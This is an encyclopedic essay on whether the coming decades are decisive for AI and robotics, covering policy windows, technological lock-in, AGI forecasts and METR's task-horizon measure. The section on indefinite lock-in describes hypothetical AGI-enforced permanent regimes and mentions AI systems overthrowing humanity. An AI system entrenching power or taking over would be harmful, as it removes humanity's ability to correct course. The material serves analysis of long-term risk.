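# Are the Coming Decades Decisive for Robotics and AI? Time Windows and the Case for Urgent Policy

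## What is claimed when the coming decades are called decisive?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines able to perceive, learn, reason and act. Robotics is the engineering of machines that do some of this with a body, such as self-driving cars, warehouse arms and delivery drones. Since the 1950s, some scientists, philosophers and officials have argued that the people alive while these technologies mature will have unusual influence over what comes afterwards. They think choices about robotics and AI in the next few years or decades will shape the long-run future, because some of today's options will later be unavailable. If they are right, governments, companies and donors have a reason to act now that they wouldn't have if they could make the same choices just as well later.

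Much of the debate concerns systems far more capable than a chatbot or a robot vacuum cleaner. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A superintelligence would be far better than the best humans at nearly all of it. Writers set different thresholds for both, so a forecast of either means little unless its author says what would count.

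### Windows, closing dates and openings

People who warn that "the window is closing" can mean either that an option's closing date is near or that its decision window is about to end. The closing date is the time after which the option is no longer feasible, or only at a far higher cost. The decision window is the period in which a choice can still change an outcome at acceptable cost. It ends before the closing date because of lead time, which for public policy is the time from starting work on a rule or institution to its taking effect. Suppose a town plans to resurface its main street in September. A larger storm drain adds little to the bill if it is laid before the new asphalt, but afterwards the town would have to break up the new road to lay it. The closing date for laying the drain cheaply is therefore September. If the contractor needs four months to order the pipe and dig the trench,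 the decision window ends at the beginning of May.

Now suppose a storm floods the cellars in January. The local paper writes about little else, the town engineer already has a drawing of the bigger drain, and the councillors face an election in the spring. For a few weeks the proposal would pass easily. This is a political opening, a short period in which a proposal can be adopted because attention, a ready solution and political will coincide. The American political scientist John Kingdon called it a "policy window" in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). In his account, problems, proposals and politics are three streams that mostly run separately, and a measure passes when they meet.

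The two periods need not overlap. By March the cellars are dry and the political opening has passed, but the council can still order the cheap drain for another two months. If the flood had come in October, the town would have had enough attention and political will, but a new road would have been in the way. So a surge of interest in AI among politicians is no evidence that an option is about to close, and an option can close when politicians are paying no attention to it.

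### From "the hour is very late" to "the rest of this decade"

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), made an early version of the claim. In the revised edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1954), he expected computing machines to take over repetitive factory work and most routine clerical work. He roughly estimated that the new tools would take ten to twenty years to come into full use. He thought another great war would cut this to less than five, much as the Battle of Britain had sped up the development of radar. He predicted unemployment far worse than that of the depression of the 1930s.

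"The hour is very late", Wiener wrote at the end of a chapter on machines that make decisions. He had in mind a moral choice about people. He feared that a ruler or ruling group would use such machines to increase its control over everyone else, and he thought his own country was rich in "know-how" but poor in "know-what", the ability to decide what its purposes should be. He did not think the matter was lost, and two meetings with business managers had left him less pessimistic than when the first edition came out in 1950.

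A few years later he made a point about speed that much of the case for early action still relies on. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) accepted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but argued that they may understand it too late. A driver can hit a wall before he senses that he should brake. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output can go bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Both examples require only that the machine run faster than the people who are supposed to correct it, even if it is neither clever nor hostile. Wiener concluded that understanding of machines has to develop in step with their performance.

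Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher who worked on the ethics of future generations, made his claim about centuries rather than decades. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, collects his statements. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit wrote that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In *On What Matters* (2011), he wrote that "we live during the hinge of history" because science would soon give people even greater powers over their surroundings, themselves and their successors. If they used these powers wisely for a few centuries, humanity would survive "its most dangerous and decisive period", and its descendants could then spread through the galaxy. MacAskill also quotes him as saying that what mattered most was to "avoid ending human history". These remarks are about technology as a whole and don't single out AI. Parfit gave no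 argument for them except in a 2015 talk in Oxford, where he said that a single disaster, such as a large asteroid, can wipe out a species that lives on one planet, so the danger falls once people have settled others. MacAskill goes on to dispute Parfit's claim.

Writers who focused on AI narrowed the claim from centuries to decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) MacAskill also quotes, gave human-level machine intelligence "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by the middle of this century, with superintelligence perhaps following fairly soon. In Bostrom's account, the first superintelligence might gain such a large advantage that its goals would determine how the resources of the reachable universe are used. Extinction is one outcome he considers, but his reasoning also implies that a period could be decisive if humanity survived it with one set of values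 permanently fixed.

Two years later, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) made a much more modest claim. For this report, Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asked a panel of seventeen specialists how AI would affect a typical North American city by 2030. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It said that no general-purpose AI existed and that superhuman robots were probably impossible. It expected self-driving cars to be most people's first experience of AI with a body, and the cost of reliable mechanical parts to limit other robots to narrow jobs for the foreseeable future.

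Yet the same panel wrote that society was at "a crucial juncture" in deciding how to deploy AI in ways that promote freedom, equality and transparency, and that near-term design and policy decisions were likely to have "long-lasting influences". Barbara Grosz, who chaired the committee that oversees the study, said in Robohub's *What artificial intelligence will look like in 2030* (2016) that "now is the time" to address the design, ethical and policy problems, because early work would produce better systems and more suitable rules. The panel thought the fairness of ordinary life with specialised machines was at stake, which shows that one can consider the present a turning point for AI without expecting AGI.

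Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity's power to destroy itself has outgrown its wisdom and that "over the next few centuries, humanity will be tested". According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. An existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. The largest part of this risk comes from AI that does not share human aims, which he estimates has about a one in ten chance of causing such a catastrophe.

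This figure is why Ord thinks the period must be short. At a constant risk of one in six per century, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for *n* centuries is (5/6)ⁿ, which is about 40% for five centuries and 16% for ten. Unless people reduce the risk, catastrophe will probably happen eventually. Ord therefore concludes that "we must act now", in a passage that the blog post *Ord on the precipice that faces us* reproduces.

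In Meta's 2025 public letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the rest of the decade seemed likely to be "the decisive period for determining the path this technology will take". VentureBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg says developing superintelligence is now in sight* gives the alternatives as a tool for "personal empowerment" and a force aimed at replacing much of society. Meta was selling the former, and the letter contrasted this with rivals' aim of automating work. Fortune (2025) noted that the offer, personal AI in a pair of smart glasses, looked modest beside the sums Meta was spending. Zuckerberg's statement may be true, but it is weak evidence because a firm recruiting researchers and customers has its own reasons to call the next five years decisive.

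The period has generally shrunk from centuries to decades to years, although Wiener was already thinking in decades in 1954 and Ord returned to centuries in 2020. Much of the difference comes from what each of them thought was at stake. Parfit and Ord meant survival, and it may well take centuries before people are safe from their own inventions. Bostrom was also concerned with whose values would govern whatever future takes place. Wiener and the AI100 panel were concerned with how people would live and work alongside machines that could already be foreseen, and Zuckerberg largely with what kind of product an industry would build. These claims should not be counted as support for a single proposition, because someone can accept that the next few years will settle which kind of AI assistant people use and still deny that anything in the year 3000 depends on it.

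### The argument in five premises

Despite these differences, most calls for early action on AI and robots have roughly the following structure, though few authors write it out in full.

1. Very capable AI systems and robots may come within decades.
2. Choices that people make before or during their arrival will persist.
3. Some options that are open now will close.
4. Institutions need years to act.
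5. People today can tell well enough which choices are better.
6. Therefore work must begin now.

The opening premise is a claim about probability, because of the word "may", so a late arrival would not refute it. Refuting it would take good reason to think that the chance of very capable systems within a few decades is negligible, for example because current methods have a ceiling well below human ability and no successor is in sight. The premise could hold for software but not for robots if dependable hardware stays as expensive as the AI100 panel expected. How capable the systems must be depends on the version of the argument. Bostrom's requires superintelligence, whereas the AI100 panel's required only specialised systems in wide use.

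Early choices about a technology would not persist if societies usually revised them after seeing the results. Societies do repeal laws, replace technical standards and refit buildings, and a later technology can make decisions about an earlier one irrelevant. The best-known reason to expect early choices to persist is David Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects.

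Whether a choice lasts is a separate question from whether its alternatives remain available. A town may keep a small drain for eighty years out of habit, even though it could afford a larger one the whole time. An option can also disappear without anyone deciding against it, as when the road is paved before the council has met. The third premise is false if the alternatives will be about as easy to adopt later, or if good new options appear about as fast as old ones disappear. AI could itself create some new options, for example by making it easier to check whether a country is keeping to an agreement.

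The premise about institutions fails if they can move quickly when they have to. Legislatures sometimes pass emergency laws within weeks, and officials can keep a draft ready until they need it. If an option closes in 2040, work on a treaty to protect it has to start in 2026 if the treaty takes fourteen years to negotiate and bring into force, but can wait until 2036 if it takes four, which would give diplomats ten more years of evidence. The European Parliament's 2017 request for civil-law rules on robots was an early attempt to start in time.

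The remaining premise, the fifth, concerns foresight. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who had the chance to shape the entire future of the species but no way of knowing it. In MacAskill's terms, this person lives at a pivotal time but not an influential one, because people cannot increase expected good through an opportunity they cannot recognise. If people today are in that position about AI, this premise is false and early action is a gamble, and persistence makes a mistake worse because a bad rule would last as long as a good one.

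The premise can also fail when informed people agree that the moment matters but disagree about what to do. The AI100 panel worried about too much caution early on, because a fearful public might slow AI down or drive it underground, which would delay the work that makes it safe. Ord wants his readers to start by managing the risks. Both could accept the other four premises and still support different laws.

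The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because "work" can mean research, draft legislation or, as the AI100 panel recommended, more technical expertise inside government, as well as a ban or a treaty. These first three cost less and are easier to reverse, so the fifth premise is easier to defend for them. The premises must also all be true of the same option. If a choice closes in ten years and a parliament could settle it in six months, there is no hurry. There is also no hurry if an institution takes thirty years to build but people could build it equally well in 2080. An argument for starting now therefore has to name the option, give some reason for its closing date, and estimate how long the preparations would take.

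## Why might early choices about robots and AI be hard to undo?

Some writers say that early choices about AI will persist for decades. For example, a city that lays out its kerbs, loading bays and charging points for one kind of delivery robot may keep them for forty years, long after the reasons for preferring that robot have gone. Other writers say that a choice made this century could last as long as civilisation does. Historians can study persistence over decades and argue about how common it is and how much harm it does. Persistence for as long as civilisation lasts has no precedent, so the case for it has to rest on what future technology would make possible.

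### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the dilemma now named after him. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, and by the time the need is plain, change has become expensive, difficult and slow (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018).

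Collingridge's example was the motor car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change the design and use of cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Later generations could see both, but by then the car was very hard to change. One reason is that technologies come to depend on each other, so changing one means changing many. A second, political reason is that more groups gain an interest in keeping a technology as it is. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how these groups obstruct control once the risks are clear. If Collingridge is right, the window for decisions about a new technology tends to close at about the time people find out what they would have liked to do with it.

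Collingridge advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct rather than rely on better forecasting, which he didn't think would help. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and then undo it at little expense. A city would follow this advice by licensing delivery robots on ten streets for two years instead of rebuilding its pavements for them.

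Croy, a philosopher, thinks Collingridge's advice to keep technologies correctable undermines itself. Correctability costs money, because someone has to watch for errors and keep the alternatives in working order. Nobody can tell how much to spend without some idea of how frequent and severe the errors will be, and Collingridge denies that anyone can know this early on. In 1908, for example, nobody had the foresight or the equipment to monitor cars for air pollution. Croy thinks most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. People in 1990 couldn't foresee everything about electric cars, but they could foresee much more than their great-grandparents had about petrol cars. By the same reasoning, self-driving taxis are fairly predictable, since cities have a century of experience with taxis. AGI has no close predecessor, so Collingridge's pessimism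 fits it better.

Croy recommends developing several alternatives at once while knowledge is scarce, and making sure that some of them are easy to correct. This works only while the alternatives survive, and a market may eliminate them before anyone knows which was best.

### How a market can settle on one robot

W. Brian Arthur, an economist then at Stanford, showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) how early choices can become hard to undo even if every buyer acts sensibly. He assumed that a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. A widely used robot, for example, has more trained mechanics, more software and cheaper spare parts than a rare one.

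Suppose two robot platforms, A and B, go on sale at the same time. Hospitals prefer A by 10 units of value, and warehouses prefer B by 10. Each sale of a platform adds 1 unit to its value for everyone. Buyers arrive one at a time, and each is equally likely to be a hospital or a warehouse. If the two platforms are worth the same to a buyer, a hospital chooses A and a warehouse chooses B.

At first each hospital buys A and each warehouse buys B, so A's lead, *d* (sales of A minus sales of B), goes up or down by one as if by coin toss. For a warehouse, B is worth 10 − *d* more than A. Once A leads by 11, this difference is negative, so warehouses buy A too. From then on every sale widens the lead, and no later buyer has a reason to choose B. Likewise, B takes the whole market if it gets 11 ahead.

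| A's lead | What a warehouse gains by choosing B over A | Chance that A ends up with the market |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 | 9 | 55% |
| 5 | 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 0 | 95% |
| 11 | −1 | 100% |

The chances in the last column are (*d* + 11)/22. This formula comes from the theory of random walks, which the online mathematical appendix *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* applies to the contest. At the start, a single sale changes the chances by about 4.5 percentage points, whether the cause is a hospital manager reading a good review or a fire that makes a warehouse owner postpone a purchase.

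The contest takes 121 sales on average. Each sale changes a lead of *d* to *d* + 1 or *d* − 1 with equal probability. The average of (*d* + 1)² and (*d* − 1)² is *d*² + 1, so the square of the lead grows by an average of one per sale. The contest ends when the lead reaches 11, which makes its square 121.

A government can use subsidies to influence which option wins. If it pays 2 units to everyone who buys A from the first day, warehouses switch to A when it leads by 9 instead of 11, and hospitals don't switch to B until B leads by 13. This raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 59%. To guarantee that A wins, the government can instead pay each warehouse just enough to choose A until A leads by 11, then stop. This takes eleven sales. The payment a warehouse needs falls from 11 units at the start to 1 unit at the end, and hospitals need nothing, so the expected total is about 33 units.

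Suppose instead that it waits until A leads by 100 and then decides that B would have been better. A subsidy of 2 units would no longer change any purchases. It would have to offer 90 units to persuade a warehouse to choose B, and more than 110 to persuade a hospital. Cutting A's lead to 10 would reopen the contest but still leave A ahead, and it would cost about 5,000 units, roughly 150 times as much as deciding the contest at the start.

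In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the work, Arthur (1983) argued that a small subsidy cannot bring back a technology that has lost, while a large one can overshoot and drive out the winner. A government that wants to keep both alive therefore has very little room for error. Arthur suggested that the authorities might pay to explore promising but less popular technologies. They would have to do so before one technology wins the market, when they know least about which ones deserve the money.

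In the example with hospitals and warehouses, neither result is better for everyone. Arthur also described a case in which all buyers lose. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article by the economic historian Puffert, reproduces the figures. Technology A is worth 10 to its first buyer and gains 1 unit with every ten sales. Technology B is worth 4 at first but gains 3 units with every ten sales. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive, so every later buyer chooses it too. After ninety sales A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 after the same number.

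The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that a company that owned B could profit by preventing this outcome. It could sell B below cost to the early buyers and raise the price later. Their objection is strong where companies own the competing products, as they do with most robots, and can foresee how those products will improve. It is weaker for a shared standard that nobody owns, or when nobody yet knows that B will improve faster. The outcome also depends on the advantage of popularity growing without limit. If mechanics and software are good enough after the first thousand robots, further sales add little and both platforms can survive.

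### The dispute over the typewriter keyboard

Economists have argued most about whether any real market has behaved like Arthur's, and the usual example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer whose early typewriter jammed when a typist struck keys in rapid succession. Sholes rearranged the letters to reduce the jams, and mechanics at Remington, the arms manufacturer, finished the layout in 1873. It still had little hold on the market at the start of the 1880s, when there were probably not many more than 5,000 such machines in the United States. Rival designs without the jamming problem soon offered a more sensible layout.

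Touch typing changed this because, from its beginnings in the late 1880s, people learned it on Remington's QWERTY layout. That gave offices a reason to buy machines with this layout, which in turn gave new typists a reason to learn it. By the mid-1890s the industry was converging on QWERTY, just as better machines were removing the engineering reason for it.

Paul David, an economic historian, named three conditions that produced this result. The keyboard and the typist's skill had to match. Each additional user made the system cheaper for the others. And investment in skill was nearly irreversible, because typists could not easily relearn, although manufacturers could rearrange the keys at little cost. David thought the market had standardised too early on the wrong system. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s that were supposed to show that retraining a typist on the rival Dvorak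 keyboard paid for itself within ten days.

In *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), Liebowitz and Margolis describe their search for the Navy study. Many libraries could not supply a copy, and they eventually found one at the headquarters of an organisation that promotes the Dvorak keyboard. In the experiment, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak machines and went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. A comparison group of 18 typists had further training on QWERTY and gained 28%. But the experimenters compared the first test with the last for the Dvorak group, and the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four for the QWERTY group. Averaging raised the QWERTY group's starting speed and lowered its final speed. The change to the starting speed alone cut the group's measured gain by almost half. The Navy's leading expert on such studies was August Dvorak, who held the patent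 on the keyboard, and a later investigator reported that Dvorak had run the experiment himself.

This removes the best evidence that the world chose a much worse keyboard, but it doesn't show that history was irrelevant to the choice. As Puffert points out, Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's claim about who taught touch typing. They suggested that makers of rival machines could have trained typists too, but gave no evidence that those makers did so in the years that mattered. The studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put QWERTY's disadvantage at 2 to 6 per cent, and the design researcher Donald Norman puts it at about 10 per cent. Even at 10 per cent, the cost of switching probably exceeds the benefit.

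The QWERTY layout was not random either. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, calculated how often a typist copying *A Tale of Two Cities* on an 1896 Remington would strike two letters whose typebars lay side by side, which caused jams. This happened about once in 860 words with QWERTY, once in 27 with the Dvorak layout, and once in 14 with an alphabetical layout. Sholes's layout solved the jamming problem well, but people kept using it for more than a century after the problem had disappeared, which is what David meant by path dependence.

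The critics were mainly concerned with whether markets fail, but urgency depends on how long a choice lasts and how much it costs. QWERTY has lasted for about 150 years at a small cost. If all early choices about robots were like this, they would be hard to undo, but there would be little reason to hurry. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, David replies that path dependence has subtler policy implications than the critics supposed. He had argued in the 1980s that a market can settle on one option before anyone knows what the alternatives are worth. That is a reason to postpone a commitment, but it doesn't justify a government picking the winner.

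### Wagons, robot software and e-mail

Keeping old equipment can be much more expensive than keeping an old keyboard. In 1915 the economist Thorstein Veblen mocked the "silly little bobtailed carriages" that carried British coal. Larger wagons would have been cheaper to run, but tracks, terminals and unloading gear were all built for small ones, and the railways would have saved little until most of the small wagons had gone. Collieries owned many of them, and the law required the railways to carry them or pay compensation. One historian whose work Puffert reports estimated that modern wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56%. The small wagons stayed in use for more than thirty years after Veblen's complaint, until the government nationalised both the railways and the mines after the Second World War. Both the physical equipment and property rights had stood in the way, and the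 problem was soon solved once the rights changed.

A warehouse with shelves, floors and lifts built around one make of robot is in a similar position to the railways. Robot software has already had a milder version of this problem. The Robot Operating System, or ROS, is free software that many laboratories use to connect a robot's sensors, motors and programs. Its first version was meant for research, and any program on the same network could send a robot commands without proving its identity. To correct this and other limits, the developers wrote a successor, ROS 2, because changing the original would have broken programs that people already relied on. The first full release of ROS 2 came out in December 2017, and the developers supported the original until May 2025. The early choice could be undone, but doing so meant more than seven years with two incompatible systems.

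The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which academics wrote at the state governor's request, applies the same idea to AI. It argues from the founding of the internet that early decisions about design and governance can have very long-lasting effects. Security is the obvious example. The 1982 standard for sending e-mail included no check that the sender's address was genuine. Engineers added checks some twenty years later, but these help only if both the sending and receiving systems use them, and people still forge addresses.

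The precedent applies to some parts of AI more than others. Everyone who sends e-mail has to use the same protocol, whereas a company can often replace the AI model behind its customer service over a weekend without its customers having to do anything. Liebowitz and Margolis made a similar point about computing in general, where Windows displaced DOS although DOS had nearly the whole market. The parts of AI most likely to last for decades are those that many parties must share, such as the rules by which AI agents identify themselves to each other, and those built into physical infrastructure, such as roads and buildings laid out for particular machines.

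### Could a choice last indefinitely?

MacAskill, who in 2020 disputed Parfit's claim about the hinge of history, argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that some choices might hold for a million years, though nothing in the cases above suggests this. He is answering people who think that, apart from extinction, the effects of anything done today will eventually fade.

MacAskill first points out that many of these people already assume, without admitting it, that some differences between civilisations will last. If AI systems overthrew humanity, they would probably build a civilisation of their own. Someone who thinks this would be bad for the long-term future is comparing that civilisation with a human one and expects the difference to last. MacAskill sees no reason to accept that comparison but dismiss every comparison between futures that humans control.

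He also sets a demanding standard. An effect must be one that could easily have gone the other way, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and change how good people should expect the future to be. He prefers "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in" because "lock-in" suggests a state that nobody could leave, whereas in the cases he fears most, the people in power could change course but never want to. *AGI and Lock-in*, a paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the definition of lock-in he likes best. A feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was quite uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards.

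The three also describe the most detailed mechanism, which MacAskill retells. In their scenario, one country, company or alliance dominates the world after AGI arrives and wants its constitution to last forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It builds every military and police robot to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from making robots that don't. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no single fire or attack can destroy it. The working copies will learn and may drift from their purpose, so the dominant power periodically reloads the original to check on them. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant.

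Two countries without a common ruler could enforce a treaty the same way if each could verify that the other's robots would obey it. To verify this, people would need to read an AGI's goals from its internal workings, which they cannot yet do reliably.

The other mechanisms remove things that have always interrupted those in power. Rulers die, but MacAskill imagines Stalin making a digital copy of himself and then staffing the Politburo, the army and the police with more copies. Children reject their parents' values, but future rulers may be able to choose the values of the people and AI systems that come after them, and would then hardly need police. Even without a dictator, a generation convinced of its own morality could design the next one to agree, ending a process that has often improved moral views. People also change their own minds, but if they gain precise control over their beliefs,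 a zealot could make his faith immune to evidence, and others might do something similar under social pressure.

Inventions and rivals have also brought down many regimes. MacAskill expects invention to slow eventually, because there is only so much to discover, and a world with a single dominant power would have no rivals. He also describes how early choices could last without a dominant power. If a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settles it can keep it. The division of space would then depend heavily on who was strong or rich when settlement began, or on the rule people had adopted for sharing it. He thinks settlement could begin soon after an intelligence explosion, since launching small probes to every star in the galaxy would take only minutes or hours of the sun's energy output.

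MacAskill believes the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose there are only two possible futures, a good one worth 100 and an empty one worth 0, and that they are equally likely. The variance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 100², or 2,500. If people learned by 2100 that the chance of the good future was 79%, or that it was 21%, the variance would be about 1,660, a third less. In this example, the odds move from even to nearly four to one, for or against the good future. That would be a great deal for one century to settle, though most of the uncertainty would remain. The figure is MacAskill's judgement, and someone who accepted that every mechanism is possible could still put it at 3% if they thought each was unlikely to be used.

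### Hanson's objections and the record so far

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, criticized an earlier version of the argument, which MacAskill published in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson objects that immortality would not by itself fix a mind's values. Firms, cities and nations can in principle last forever, yet their values change a great deal. Software doesn't age, but programmers keep changing it and it tends to decay.

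The procedure that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe is a fairly good answer to this. A firm has no perfect copy of its founder to consult, whereas the AGI's keepers would compare its working versions with a stored original. But the procedure cannot supply the original's answer to questions its makers never imagined. Even a perfect copy of James Madison, who would remember exactly what he meant by "arms", would still have to decide whether a swarm of drones counts. The ruler must also get the goals right in the first version, and researchers don't know how to do that. If they never learn, AI systems might still lock in a future that nobody had chosen.

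Hanson also objects that immortal beings can compete with each other indefinitely, so immortality doesn't bring about a single ruler. He thinks only one of MacAskill's scenarios could, the one in which a single AI system rapidly outgrows everyone else combined, and he considers it unlikely. The Forethought essay relies on a similar claim, that an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a decisive one. Hanson and MacAskill disagree here mainly about how fast and how concentrated AI progress will be, and history before AGI provides little evidence about that. The objection applies less to the space settlement route, which requires many secure owners but no single ruler. Hanson adds that even a ruler of the whole Earth would face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. Early choices might therefore not last literally forever, but that barely weakens the reasons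 to care about them.

The historical record seems to support Hanson. MacAskill lists rulers who tried to entrench themselves or their beliefs, but most of his examples show more clearly that they wanted to than that they succeeded. Mary I had Protestants burned, but within a few years Elizabeth I was punishing people for attending Catholic Mass. Pol Pot was calling for the party and the army to be purified in 1978, and the Vietnamese army drove him out of his capital in January 1979. MacAskill would reply that Mary's policy ended because she died and Pol Pot's because he had a stronger neighbour, and that AGI might remove both kinds of interruption. That reply is fair, but it means that all the evidence for permanence comes from reasoning about machines that don't exist.

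One of his examples, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, did have a lasting effect. The Cathars were a Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 they had disappeared from Europe. Permanent losses therefore seem more plausible than permanent regimes, because a destroyed religion stays gone without enforcement, while a constitution has to keep surviving new opponents.

A permanent regime would have to be far more stable than any institution has been so far. An institution with a one in a thousand chance of collapsing in any given year has an even chance of lasting about 700 years, which would make it one of the most durable in history. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need an annual risk below one in a million.

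MacAskill replies that a regime need not be so secure at the beginning. Its leaders could secure ten years in power, use those to secure another twenty, then forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage succeeds with a probability of 95%, the regime has a 42% chance of completing seventeen stages, which together last about 1.3 million years. This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that rulers can always convert time in office into twice as much future security, and past dictators found that their problems grew at least as fast as their means of control. If MacAskill is still right, the deadline for preventing a permanent regime would be the start of its first ten years, well before any of the technology for permanence exists. He thinks escape velocity may already be possible.

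Trying to prevent lock-in can also be dangerous. In his 2022 book, MacAskill described a "lock-in paradox", in which humanity may have to fix some institutions in place to prevent a worse and more complete lock-in. He wanted rules that would preserve a variety of values, and perhaps centuries of reflection before any irreversible step. Hanson replied that an authority strong enough to limit competition between nations or enforce a long period of reflection would itself be the most likely source of permanent values. Commitments that expire unless people renew them would reduce this danger, as long as the authority cannot renew them by itself.

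## How soon could the decisive developments come?

Most of MacAskill's routes to a permanent regime need AI systems far more capable than today's. Forecasts of when such systems will arrive range from 2027 to the next century. Some of this spread comes from disagreement about how fast the technology is moving, but much of it comes from forecasters predicting different events.

### What would count as arrival

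In a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, distinguish three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Later, people use it in ordinary products and workplaces. Later still, it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. AI researchers usually forecast when a capability will exist, and economists when it will change the economy. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. (Language models wrote most of the RAND text, under the direction of researchers who checked it.)

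The wording of a survey question alone can shift a forecast by decades. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who together gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same chance of machines being able to do every occupation by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the second date should not be later. The questionnaire told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption in both cases, so most of the 69-year gap probably comes from how people interpret the two questions, though Sarma and colleagues attribute it partly to the time needed for economic deployment. The date for tasks had also dropped from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. Governments can't use forecasts this unstable to decide which decade to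 plan for, but the forecasts do show that AI researchers as a group take the possibility seriously.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-range questions. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a system that beat nearly every lawyer and programmer but wrote mediocre novels would not count. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If AGI does arrive by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

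Differing definitions don't explain all the disagreement on this panel. In 2025 its members estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, so the question leaves little room for interpretation. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

Metaculus pools its users' forecasts of when the first "general AI system" will appear. The system must pass a two-hour conversation with judges who try to identify it as an AI, and it must also do physical work such as assembling a model car. The median forecast was about 2070 in 2020 and mid-2030 by February 2025, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse 2025). It then moved later, to about 2033 in early 2026, and was October 2032 in July 2026. For a "weakly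 general" system, which needs no robot, the forecast was August 2028. The forecast for the system that must also do physical work thus moved more than two years later during a year of rapid gains in software.

Sarma and colleagues find that forecasts from surveys, crowds and models based on computing power have all moved earlier since 2020, and they argue that agreement between independent methods makes the earlier dates more credible. The methods are less independent than the review suggests, because people who forecast on Metaculus read the surveys, and everybody looks at the same few charts. The review is more convincing on the methods' limits. No AGI forecast has yet resolved in a way that lets anyone check a forecaster's calibration, and a good record on questions about next year may not carry over to an event without precedent. Crowd forecasts also need a verifiable test, which makes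 their target narrower than most ideas of AGI and probably makes the predicted date earlier.

### How long a task can AI finish?

The chart that has most influenced recent forecasts comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring an AI system by its task horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs, regardless of how long the AI takes.

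METR pays experienced programmers and other specialists to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* the human time, *h* the horizon, and *k* a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *k* is 1, the agent reaches 80% success only on tasks a quarter as long. A horizon of two hours doesn't mean that an agent can do half of every two-hour job. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

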